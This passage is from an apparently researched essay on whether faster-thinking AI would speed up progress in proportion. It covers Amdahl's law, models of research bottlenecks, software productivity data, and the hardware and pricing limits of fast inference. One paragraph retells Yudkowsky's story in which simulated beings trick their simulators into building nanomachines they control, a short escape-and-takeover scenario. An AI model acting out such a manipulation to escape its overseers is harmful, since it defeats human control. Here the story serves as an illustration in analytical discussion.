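Chalmers held that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but he thought they would work particularly well together. In his example, each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations would make the machines about 2.6 times as intelligent, though such a number may not mean anything. That would take 20 years at a constant human speed, but just under four with the doublings in speed. In this example, speed affects only how soon the machines reach that level of intelligence.

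Chalmers also explained why whole brain emulation might make a mind faster without making it more intelligent. Learning software can usually be made to learn better, but making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it cleverer than the original brain. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might still find another way to produce greater-than-human intelligence much sooner than people would, and they might learn how to modify their own brains.

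In the later reply, Chalmers argued that even if no algorithm could be much better than the human one, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Fitting five years into a second takes a k of about 158 million, and the being would also have to do the work of all those people at once. The Manhattan Project also built factories, which faster thinking alone could not have done in a second. Chalmers judged that such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. By his own stipulation, the part of this gap that comes from speed isn't an increase in intelligence, but it would still put anyone competing with the being at a disadvantage.

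## The case that the rest of the work sets the pace

The second objection to the proportional view is that premise 3 is false and something besides thinking usually holds a task up, as the Manhattan Project's factories illustrate. If this is right, the gain from faster thinking depends on how much of the original time was spent thinking.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose people take one unit of time to finish a project, and let p be the share of that time they spend thinking. Everything else takes 1 − p. A mind with speedup factor k does the thinking in p/k, but the rest takes as long as before, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/k. The overall speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

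S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If 90% of a project is thinking, k = 10 makes the project 5.3 times faster, and k = 1,000,000 makes it just under 10 times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
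|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 48 | 500 | 999 |

Whether thinking takes 99% or 99.9% of the time hardly affects the overall speedup at k = 10, but it changes the speedup by a factor of ten at k = 1,000,000. People who disagree slightly about p can therefore make very different estimates when k is large, even if they agree when k is small.

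*Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's next chapter, gives an everyday example. If people at Google spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, making search 10% faster saves them only about 0.05% of their time. In the doubling argument, chip design had p = 0.5, so even infinitely fast designers could only halve the time.

The formula describes one project at a time. It assumes that thinking and waiting don't overlap, and that better planning doesn't shorten the waiting. The main replies to the objection challenge these assumptions.

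### What thinking can't hurry

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough clever thought is all it takes to solve a problem. His 2008 web essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, argues against a scenario in which a new AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories and receives the parts for nanotechnology by courier two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

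According to Kelly, nobody could work out how cells age from the existing literature alone, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. A computer can simulate a cell faster than a real cell lives, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which means waiting for them.

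Kelly expected AI to speed up science and objected mainly to the idea of instant results. The essay gives no figure for p, but it suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking were 20% of the work, even an infinitely fast mind would finish the work only 1.25 times as fast.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and the proportional view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little. He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains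 little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for results may gain little from more thought.

Amodei listed five things that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
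- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws don't bend. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amdahl's law describes the first limit. Missing data and chaos can be more serious, since they may leave a problem unsolved however long anyone waits. But Amodei expected some of the limits to weaken over the years, as AIs built better instruments or found ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

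For biology, Amodei guessed that such AIs could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about ten times. Faster thinking alone probably couldn't produce that speedup. With k = 100, biology would become ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than 9% of biologists' time now, which seems too low for a field where animal experiments take months. Amodei was also counting on the AIs' greater intelligence and on the number of copies.

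He was very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take a certain time and scientists have to go through a certain number of rounds of trying and learning. Yet he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. Only one or two rounds of a slow experiment might fit in a year, but many fit in a decade, with thousands of experiments running in parallel in each round.

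### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones models this kind of limit mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, research consists of many tasks that people can do, some of which machines can do too. The rate of progress is a kind of average of what gets done on each task, and a number θ determines how far the weakest tasks pull that average down.

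A power mean with exponent θ = 1 is the ordinary average, which a huge improvement in one task can raise enormously. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count most. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1. If one output grows without limit, so does the ordinary average, but the harmonic average only rises toward 2. Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 also limits the speedup to 2, and Jones treats the law as the case θ = −1.

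Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If θ = −1 and everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. This is more than the factor of 1.5 from Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 because, in the model, the laboratory can use the money it saves to hire people, which raises spending on them by half (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If AI did only half of the non-human tasks, and microscopes, accelerators and buildings stayed as they were, the factor would be 1.44.

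The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, the upper limits in the model are:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speedup therefore needs AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now, however good it is at them. If AI took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach tenfold, and if it took over 80%, about 10 times would be enough. (These figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks.)

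A speed superintelligence would do well by this measure, since it can by definition do all the thinking tasks. But Jones measures productivity per dollar. A mind that ran 50 times faster and cost 50 times as much per hour would be no more productive in the model, even though it finished sooner.

The results depend heavily on θ. Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found it was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. Their estimates came from differences between people, so applying them to machines is questionable.

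Jones also says that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. If a lifetime means the 80,000 hours of a career, the computer is nearly five million times faster, but economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. This is good evidence that speeding up one task isn't enough to speed up a whole field by the same factor. It is weaker evidence about a mind that speeds up all the thinking, because economists still chose the questions and interpreted the answers at human speed.

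Speedups far smaller than tenfold would still matter. In another of Jones's examples, AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

### A room where a year passes in a day

Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores the question using a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter the room, where a year passes for each day outside, so k = 365. Nothing, including messages, can go in or out until the year is over.

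Gwern found surprisingly few uses for a hypothetical chamber in which a year passes for each day outside. A researcher whose hard drive failed in the first week might lose the whole year. Without colleagues to point out mistakes, they could also easily spend months on a bad idea. People would age at the normal rate inside, so anyone who emerged with a dozen PhDs would have given up the best years of their life to get them.

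The room would help most in races. A hedge fund could send in its analysts and have a year's research the next day, and Google could do the same with its Android programmers. But when the programmers came out with a year's worth of improvements, people would still have to test them, review them and deliver them to customers. Gwern applied Amdahl's law to such rooms and concluded that a world with them would look much like the present one.

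The room also speeds up everything inside it, so wine and cheese would mature in days, and laboratory animals could live out their lives in weeks. As in Hutter's case, where the doctor and the patient speed up together, the experiment speeds up as much as the experimenter. Gwern thought research on ageing was the one use that might transform society. That supports Kelly, because the value of this use comes from speeding up the animals.

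A sped-up emulation would be in a different position from the people in the room, and Gwern gave four reasons:

- It can communicate. A web page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes at k = 365, but that is much better than waiting up to a year. Meanwhile the emulation can switch to another task, or slow itself down.
- It can rely on the world's power plants and chip factories, whereas people in the room have only what they brought.
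- It can get new resources while it works, and it has options that people lack.
- It does not age, so it could study for twelve PhDs without using up the best part of its life.

These differences answer most of Gwern's complaints about the room, but they don't make any experiment finish sooner. Being able to switch tasks matters most for the proportional view. If a project needs 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting, a mind with k = 1,000 does the thinking in about two hours but still has to wait the 10 days, so the project finishes about ten times sooner, as Amdahl's law predicts. The mind could start more than a hundred other projects during the wait, though. Over a year, it would finish 1,000 times as many projects as a person who also switched between projects while waiting.

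So the proportional view can be right about how many projects a fast mind finishes and wrong about how soon it finishes any one of them. To get the full factor of 1,000, the mind would need over a hundred laboratories and a supply of projects that don't depend on one another. If each project needed the result of the one before, it would gain only a factor of ten. (In AI research the scarce laboratory is computing power.)

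### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed, but a mind with time to spare could redesign the project to need less of it. A LessWrong reader commenting on Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. When k is very large, reducing the waiting matters more than any further increase in speed. In a project that is 90% thinking, halving the waiting raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 20.

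Planning experiments well could save a lot of time. Suppose a disease has 1,024 possible explanations, exactly one of which is right, and each experiment takes two weeks and gives a yes or a no. A scientist who tests one explanation at a time will need about 512 experiments on average, which take nearly 20 years. A scientist who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations will need only ten, which take 20 weeks. If the scientist can plan all ten in advance and run them side by side, the scientist will have the answer in two weeks.

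In this example, better planning makes the work more than 500 times faster, and the ten experiments could take a lot of thought to design. But more thought would not reduce their number below ten, because distinguishing 1,024 possibilities takes at least ten yes-or-no answers. Two weeks is also the minimum unless someone invents a faster kind of experiment. Real experiments give noisy results and seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, so the saving would usually be smaller.

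The redesign argument is right that p isn't fixed, and Amodei made much the same point about the long run. But this doesn't make the proportional view correct for a single project, because waiting time would have to shrink about as much as thinking time.

### How much a little data can tell

A fast mind might also learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky (2008) told a story in *That Alien Message* to answer people who say there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data.

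In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by today's standards. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about seven weeks they transmit four million bits, or half a megabyte, of what seems to be a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and by the fifth, physicists can roughly predict what they will see. They have worked out much of the physics of another universe, whose rather slow-witted inhabitants are running ours on a computer. Eventually the humans talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick one of them into mixing some vials, which produces tiny machines that the humans control. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, so k is about 60 billion.

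Yudkowsky agreed that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data, since one bit can, on average, rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But four million bits could in principle pick out one possibility from 2 to the power of four million, far more than people ever manage. He thought even Einstein fell far short of using the available evidence efficiently.

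The story also seems to illustrate the limit that Hutter suspected on what thought can do with little information. Two theories survived the first picture, and ten years of work by the whole civilisation could not decide between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which took about two minutes to arrive, counted heavily against one of them. The physicists also needed an alien to mix the vials, and the alien worked at its own speed.

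Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a physicist, argues that this is wrong, or at least misleading. For a falling apple, the predictions of Einstein's theory differ from those of Newton's by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A mind might still think of general relativity, and Yudkowsky did say that it might not be the favourite hypothesis, but the three frames could not show which theory was right.

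Extra thinking should help most where the data already exist and nobody has worked through them properly. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A faster thinker might have seen this much sooner. But this is easy to say in hindsight, because observations that looked just as promising and led nowhere are harder to remember.

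Learning more from each piece of data doesn't help where no data exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued that this is true of most practical tasks, because people have written plenty about them but left few records of the steps. One of Reed's examples is choosing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Simulations may not fill the gap either. Reed pointed out that nobody can simulate customers' choices without knowing what they want, and Hutter listed discovering new physics among things that would be harder or impossible inside a virtual world.

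Reed also described preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within five minutes of the start. This is one player's experience, and Reed admits to being bad at the game, but it is a fair example of what happens when someone thinks for a long time without new information. Once play began, a fast mind could at least make a new plan between moves.

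### Medicine, mathematics and software

How much waiting remains depends on the field. Jones contrasts pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, with drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks.

Medicine has some of the longest waits. Experiments on people often take years, according to Amodei, and studies of long-term effects can take decades. A trial that counts how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however quickly anyone analyses the results.

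Better thinking could shorten some trials indirectly, by producing more effective drugs. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. As a rule of thumb, a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish. Even at that faster pace, if each drug had to build on the results of the last, only a few rounds would fit into five years at any k.

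Pure mathematics involves much less waiting. If waiting takes up 0.1% of the time, a faster mind can speed up the work by at most a factor of 1,000. Other mathematicians would still need ordinary time to understand a new proof, but a fast mind could build on it without waiting for them. Gwern doubted, though, that mathematics is urgent enough for many people to pay extra for speed.

The best data on what happens when part of the work speeds up come from software, which looks at first like another field that is nearly all thought. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output. The tools included autocomplete, agents that write code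 alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone.

Developers record their changes in bundles called commits, propose them to colleagues in pull requests, and package a version of the program as a release. The table shows the combined effect of the tools at each stage.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
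| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the figure for commits includes autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. The researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Without the agents, commits still rose by 140%.

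If commits are a rough measure of coding speed, k is 2.4 and S is 1.3. Amdahl's law then gives a p of about 0.4, and even infinitely fast coding would make releases only about 1.7 times as frequent. Demirer and colleagues used a more detailed model and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. In Jones's terms, this is θ = −3, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law. It would reduce Jones's first result from 2.25 to about 1.7.

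Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet; the data don't show which.

The study is strong evidence that speeding up one stage can leave the final output almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence about a speed superintelligence, because much of the work that delayed the developers was itself thinking. People had to review the code and decide whether to release it, working at k = 1. Today's tools can't simply take over that job. Reed notes that on one widely used test of AI coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. But a mind that could do everything a human engineer does could review its own code at full speed, which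 would make p much higher than 0.4. Users would still need time to find the new apps and try them.

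## How fast digital minds can run, and what speed costs

The proportional view depends on hardware that can run a mind k times as fast, at a price somebody will pay. People often guess how large k could be by comparing neurons with chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion clock cycles a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, but that doesn't establish that a mind running on a chip would think ten million times faster.

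Ege Erdil (2024) objected in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that one clock cycle is far too short for a useful step of thought. Erdil's example was the Nvidia A100, a GPU (graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) with a clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz. Fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles. Language models work mainly by multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Any matrix multiplication takes an A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one big enough to keep the whole chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

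A typical model has about 100 layers, and in each layer the chip has to do at least two multiplications one after the other. The time per token is therefore

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

or 50 tokens a second. That is 28 million clock cycles for less than one word, which uses up the chip's whole advantage and more. A brain also needs many firings per word, though. Somebody speaking at 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds over each one, long enough for a neuron to fire 80 times. Neither the firing rate nor the clock speed tells us how fast anything thinks.

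Erdil also argued that the AI models of 2024 didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, enough to run those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This argument is less convincing, because a brain can't use its capacity to run a language model, and nobody writes 1,000 tokens a second. A commenter replied that what matters is how fast a system solves problems, and that AI had been far faster than people at every task it could do. Erdil answered that chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match the best human players only if given vastly more time.

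The figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date, since OpenAI has served a leading model at up to 750. Even for the A100, it was not a hard limit, because the estimate assumed that the owner wanted to keep the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. The time these multiplications take therefore doesn't explain why companies didn't sell that speed in 2024.

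### One token at a time

A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. It can't start on the hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth, so it must write serially. But it can read the words of a question in parallel, because they are all there from the start.

To write one token, the chips run the whole text through the model's layers, using its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory next to a GPU's arithmetic units, so the GPU keeps them in a larger, slower memory and rereads them for every token. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes it 21 milliseconds, so a single H100 can't write more than about 47 tokens a second for any one user, however fast its arithmetic is.

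However, the GPU can use each reading of the weights for many users at once, by applying each weight it fetches to every conversation in the batch. On an H100, the arithmetic for about 300 users takes as long as one reading of the weights. If the chip had to read only the weights, extra users up to that number would add almost no time.

But each conversation also has stored notes of its own, which the model consults for every token and which nobody else can share. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives figures for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters (another word for weights). The weights take up 244 gigabytes, and the notes for one very long conversation take up 36. Suppose a company rents eight H100s for $2 an hour each. If reading from memory were the only thing that took time, the company could offer:

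| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 | $47 |
| 4 | 68 | 272 | $16 |
| 11 | 41 | 454 | $10 |

The memory can hold at most eleven conversations. A user who has the machine alone gets 2.3 times the speed but pays 4.8 times as much per token, because no other users share the cost of reading the weights.

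*Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture* (Solmaz, 2026) reports a similar analysis by Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX. Pope compares a server to a railway on which a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not, carrying one token for every user on board. The interval is about how long a GPU takes to read its entire memory once. It has barely changed over many generations of chips because makers increased memory size and speed together. A train with one user on board can cost up to a thousand times as much per token as a full one.

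Pope also explained why money can't buy unlimited speed. Even when serving one user, the chips must read all the weights for each token, which sets a minimum time per token for any given hardware. A slow mode wouldn't be much cheaper than normal service, because each user's arithmetic and stored context cost the same however long the user waits.

### Why adding chips stops helping

The obvious way around the memory limit is to split the weights among more chips, so that each chip has less to read. With 26 chips, reading the weights takes a twenty-sixth of the time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's 2025 paper, calculates that if the network between the chips caused no delays, a company could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, indefinitely.

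The delays exist because the chips have to combine their partial results before they can go on. In a standard design this happens four times per layer. In the simple version of Erdil's model, a message takes about one microsecond to get from one chip to the next, and the number of hops grows with the square root of the number of chips. For N chips,

time per token = L × 4 × 2(√N − 1) microseconds + W / (N × B),

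where L is the number of layers, W is the size of the weights and B is how fast each chip reads its memory. The first term is the wait for the network, which grows with N, and the second is the wait for memory, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, the formula gives:

| H100 chips | Waiting for memory | Waiting for the network | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
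| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

So the model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding another 74 would slow it down. A company with 100 chips could reduce the slowdown by wiring them differently. Erdil's full calculation also includes the time it takes to start each operation, among other things, but network delay is still the main limit on speed for short texts.

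As a rule of thumb, Erdil found that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. If a speed superintelligence has to be a large model, it will run more slowly than a smaller one could. Faster memory helps, but a model's speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed. Groq's chips read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, which implies that a model would run about 2.9 times as fast on them. In practice, Groq was two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips.

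Speculative decoding avoids part of the problem. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, since checking, like reading, can be done in parallel. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and a correction rule ensures that the output has the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens, taking a tenth as long per token as the large model, and the large model accepts each with 80% probability. Each round of drafting and checking then produces about three tokens and takes 1.4 times as long as generating one token with the large model alone, which roughly doubles the speed.

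Even with this trick, Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 106 tokens a second for a language model of GPT-4's unofficially reported size, running on 460 H100s. Newer GPUs raised these limits slowly. For Llama 3 70B without speculative decoding, the maximum rose from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens a second over three generations of Nvidia chips. The larger gains since then seem to have come from changing how the chips are connected or from keeping the weights out of slow memory.

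### What companies charge for speed

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It generates about 2.5 times as many tokens per second as standard mode. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes it as the same model, so the extra charge is only for speed.

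In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke estimated that this raised the rate from about 65 to 170 tokens a second. Anthropic hadn't explained how it worked, and Goedecke guessed that the company was serving fewer users at once. A reader suggested more aggressive speculative decoding instead. The Mistral example, with 2.3 times the speed at 4.8 times the cost, makes Goedecke's guess plausible, but either explanation could be right.

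Anthropic soon cut the price. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a guide for users, lists the same 2.5-fold speedup at twice the standard rate. The guide site claudefa.st dates the change to May and reports that Anthropic added a fast mode for its top public model, Fable 5.2, in November. Because the premium fell by two-thirds in three months, it is a poor measure of what speed costs to produce. The original premium may have reflected scarce capacity or a healthy profit.

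OpenAI instead partnered with Cerebras, which makes one giant chip out of a whole silicon wafer, where other chipmakers normally cut the wafer into dozens of chips. Each giant chip has 44 gigabytes of fast memory. A large model's layers are spread over several wafers, so its weights can stay on the chips. The partnership's first product, in February 2026, was Codex-Spark, a smaller model that soon passed 1,200 tokens a second. Goedecke found that it made mistakes the full model never would. He thought six times the speed was not worth 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes.

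The August service didn't require that trade. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers could use it, and OpenAI gave no price.

At the end of September, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for the larger GPT-6 Astra. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reports that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, without any special wafers. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the GPUs. The hardware probably helped too. Pope pointed out that a Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs by fast connections, compared with eight in the previous generation, and that connections between racks are about eight times slower than those within a rack.

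Astra Ultrafast generates up to 300 tokens a second and costs $300 per million output tokens, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*最高每秒 300 个词元*, 2026). Programmers who build on the model directly get up to six times the standard speed. They pay six times the standard price, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* implies that standard Astra cost $50 per million output tokens.

| Service | Top speed, tokens per second | Speed compared with standard | Price per token compared with standard |
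|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | about 170 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Opus 4.8 fast mode, May 2026 | not given | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August 2026 | 750 | 14 times | not announced |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, September 2026 | 300 | 8 times (6 for programmers) | 6 times |

The price per token is what matters for the cost of a task. If a task takes a million tokens of output, it costs $50 on standard Astra and $300 on Ultrafast. But the customer also uses up tokens six times as quickly, so the price per hour is 36 times as high. An agent that wrote 300 tokens a second without stopping would run up a bill of $324 an hour for output alone. That is a lot for software, though a law firm might charge as much for an hour of a human's time. (Whether the money would be better spent on more copies depends on the work.)

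### How much sooner the work gets done

A top speed in tokens per second doesn't include the time to process the input, the delay before the first token or the time that tools take to respond, according to *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol hasta 14 veces* (2026), from the news site Diario TI. The article adds that OpenAI's figures of 14 times and 750 tokens per second are maximums, and that OpenAI didn't report how many requests reach them.

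*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) gives the best figure for whole tasks. Cerebras ran the standard and Ultrafast versions of the same model on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from office jobs. The Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality. Cerebras has an interest in reporting a high number, but this one is well below the advertised 14 times.

Amdahl's law can turn the two numbers into an estimate of the waiting. If p is the share of the standard running time that the model spends writing, and writing became 14 times faster, then

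(1 − p) + p/14 = 1/5.6,

which gives p = 0.885. The other 11.5% of the time did not speed up at all. Infinitely fast writing would therefore make these tasks only about 8.7 times as fast as the standard version. On Ultrafast, that 11.5% has already grown to nearly two-thirds of the running time, so the next improvement ought to go into faster tools.

The true share of waiting could be smaller, because the model may not have reached its top speed during the test. If writing was only ten times faster, the fixed share was 8.7% and the limit is about 11.5 times. A company can also raise the limit by speeding up the tools, many of which are just programs. Still, waiting already matters at a speedup of 14, even though the agent does these tasks entirely on a computer, with no laboratories or customers to wait for.

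Cerebras also reports how long two models took to answer the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. This shows little about serial speed, because the questions are independent and 2,500 copies of either model could answer them all in the time its slowest answer takes. One model may also write more than the other before it answers.

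None of these figures compares a model with a person. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, has made that comparison by paying skilled professionals to do many of the software tasks in its test suite. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up.

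According to METR, agents are faster than people partly because they write faster, but much of the advantage comes from taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, where a person would write a bit, test it and fix it. The agent also has to look up less.

"Several times" may be too high or too low as a general value of k. It may be too high because it leaves out the tasks that agents fail, where no amount of speed helped. The professionals were also new to each task, and METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be quicker. It may be too low because it doesn't cover the new fast services. If an agent is five times as fast as a person at standard speed, and Ultrafast speeds it up 5.6 times, it takes 1/28 of the time the person does. That calculation combines figures from two different sets of tasks, so it is a rough guess at best, but a k in the tens now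 seems plausible for work that a model can already do.

Comparing writing speeds would give a very different answer. Erdil put fast human typing at about one word a second. A model generating 750 tokens a second writes about 560 words a second, which would make k about 560. But most of those words are reasoning that a person would think rather than type, and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a minute of human thought.

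The number of tokens a task needs also varies between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks with 22% fewer output tokens. At the same number of tokens a second, it would write its output 1.28 times as fast. According to APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses about 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on equivalent tasks. If so, GPT-6 Astra at 300 tokens a second works as fast as Sol would at 1,000, and would finish a task sooner than Sol does at its actual speed of 750.

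### Emulations, heat and the speed of light

Emulations have much further to go. The Fudan University simulation needed 14,000 graphics processors to reach 1/120th of real speed. If speed had grown in proportion to the number of processors, reaching real speed (k = 1) would have taken about 1.7 million. The estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second implies that a single H100 could keep up with a brain. These two figures differ by a factor of more than a million, so the amount of computing an emulation would need is still very uncertain.

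In the comments on Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued for a much higher speed. Today's chips reuse the same multiplying circuits for different weights. An H100 has roughly 560,000 of them, by the engineer's estimate. If every connection in the network had its own circuit, as every synapse in the brain has its own tissue, the whole network could update at nearly the chip's clock speed. The engineer estimated that the brain effectively updates about 1,000 times a second, so the machine could be one or two million times as fast. A machine running a model with 175 billion weights this way would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

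A reply pointed out that signal delays would slow a machine that big. With 10¹⁵ circuits, about enough for a human brain, the silicon would cover roughly two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the parts could exchange signals no more than 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's rate instead of a million times. The engineer answered that designers would split the machine into thousands of chips with optical links between them, each working on a different stage. This keeps every circuit busy, but it doesn't shorten the delay when a signal has to cross the machine before the next step can start.

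Heat makes this worse, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁵ operations a second at k = 1, and that chips use 700 watts to do this, the same as an H100. A brain uses 20 watts. The power rises in proportion to k. Suppose also that the parts have to exchange signals once per millisecond of brain time. At higher speeds, that millisecond takes less real time, so light travels less far in it.

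| Speedup factor | Power | Distance light travels in one millisecond of brain time |
|---|---|---|
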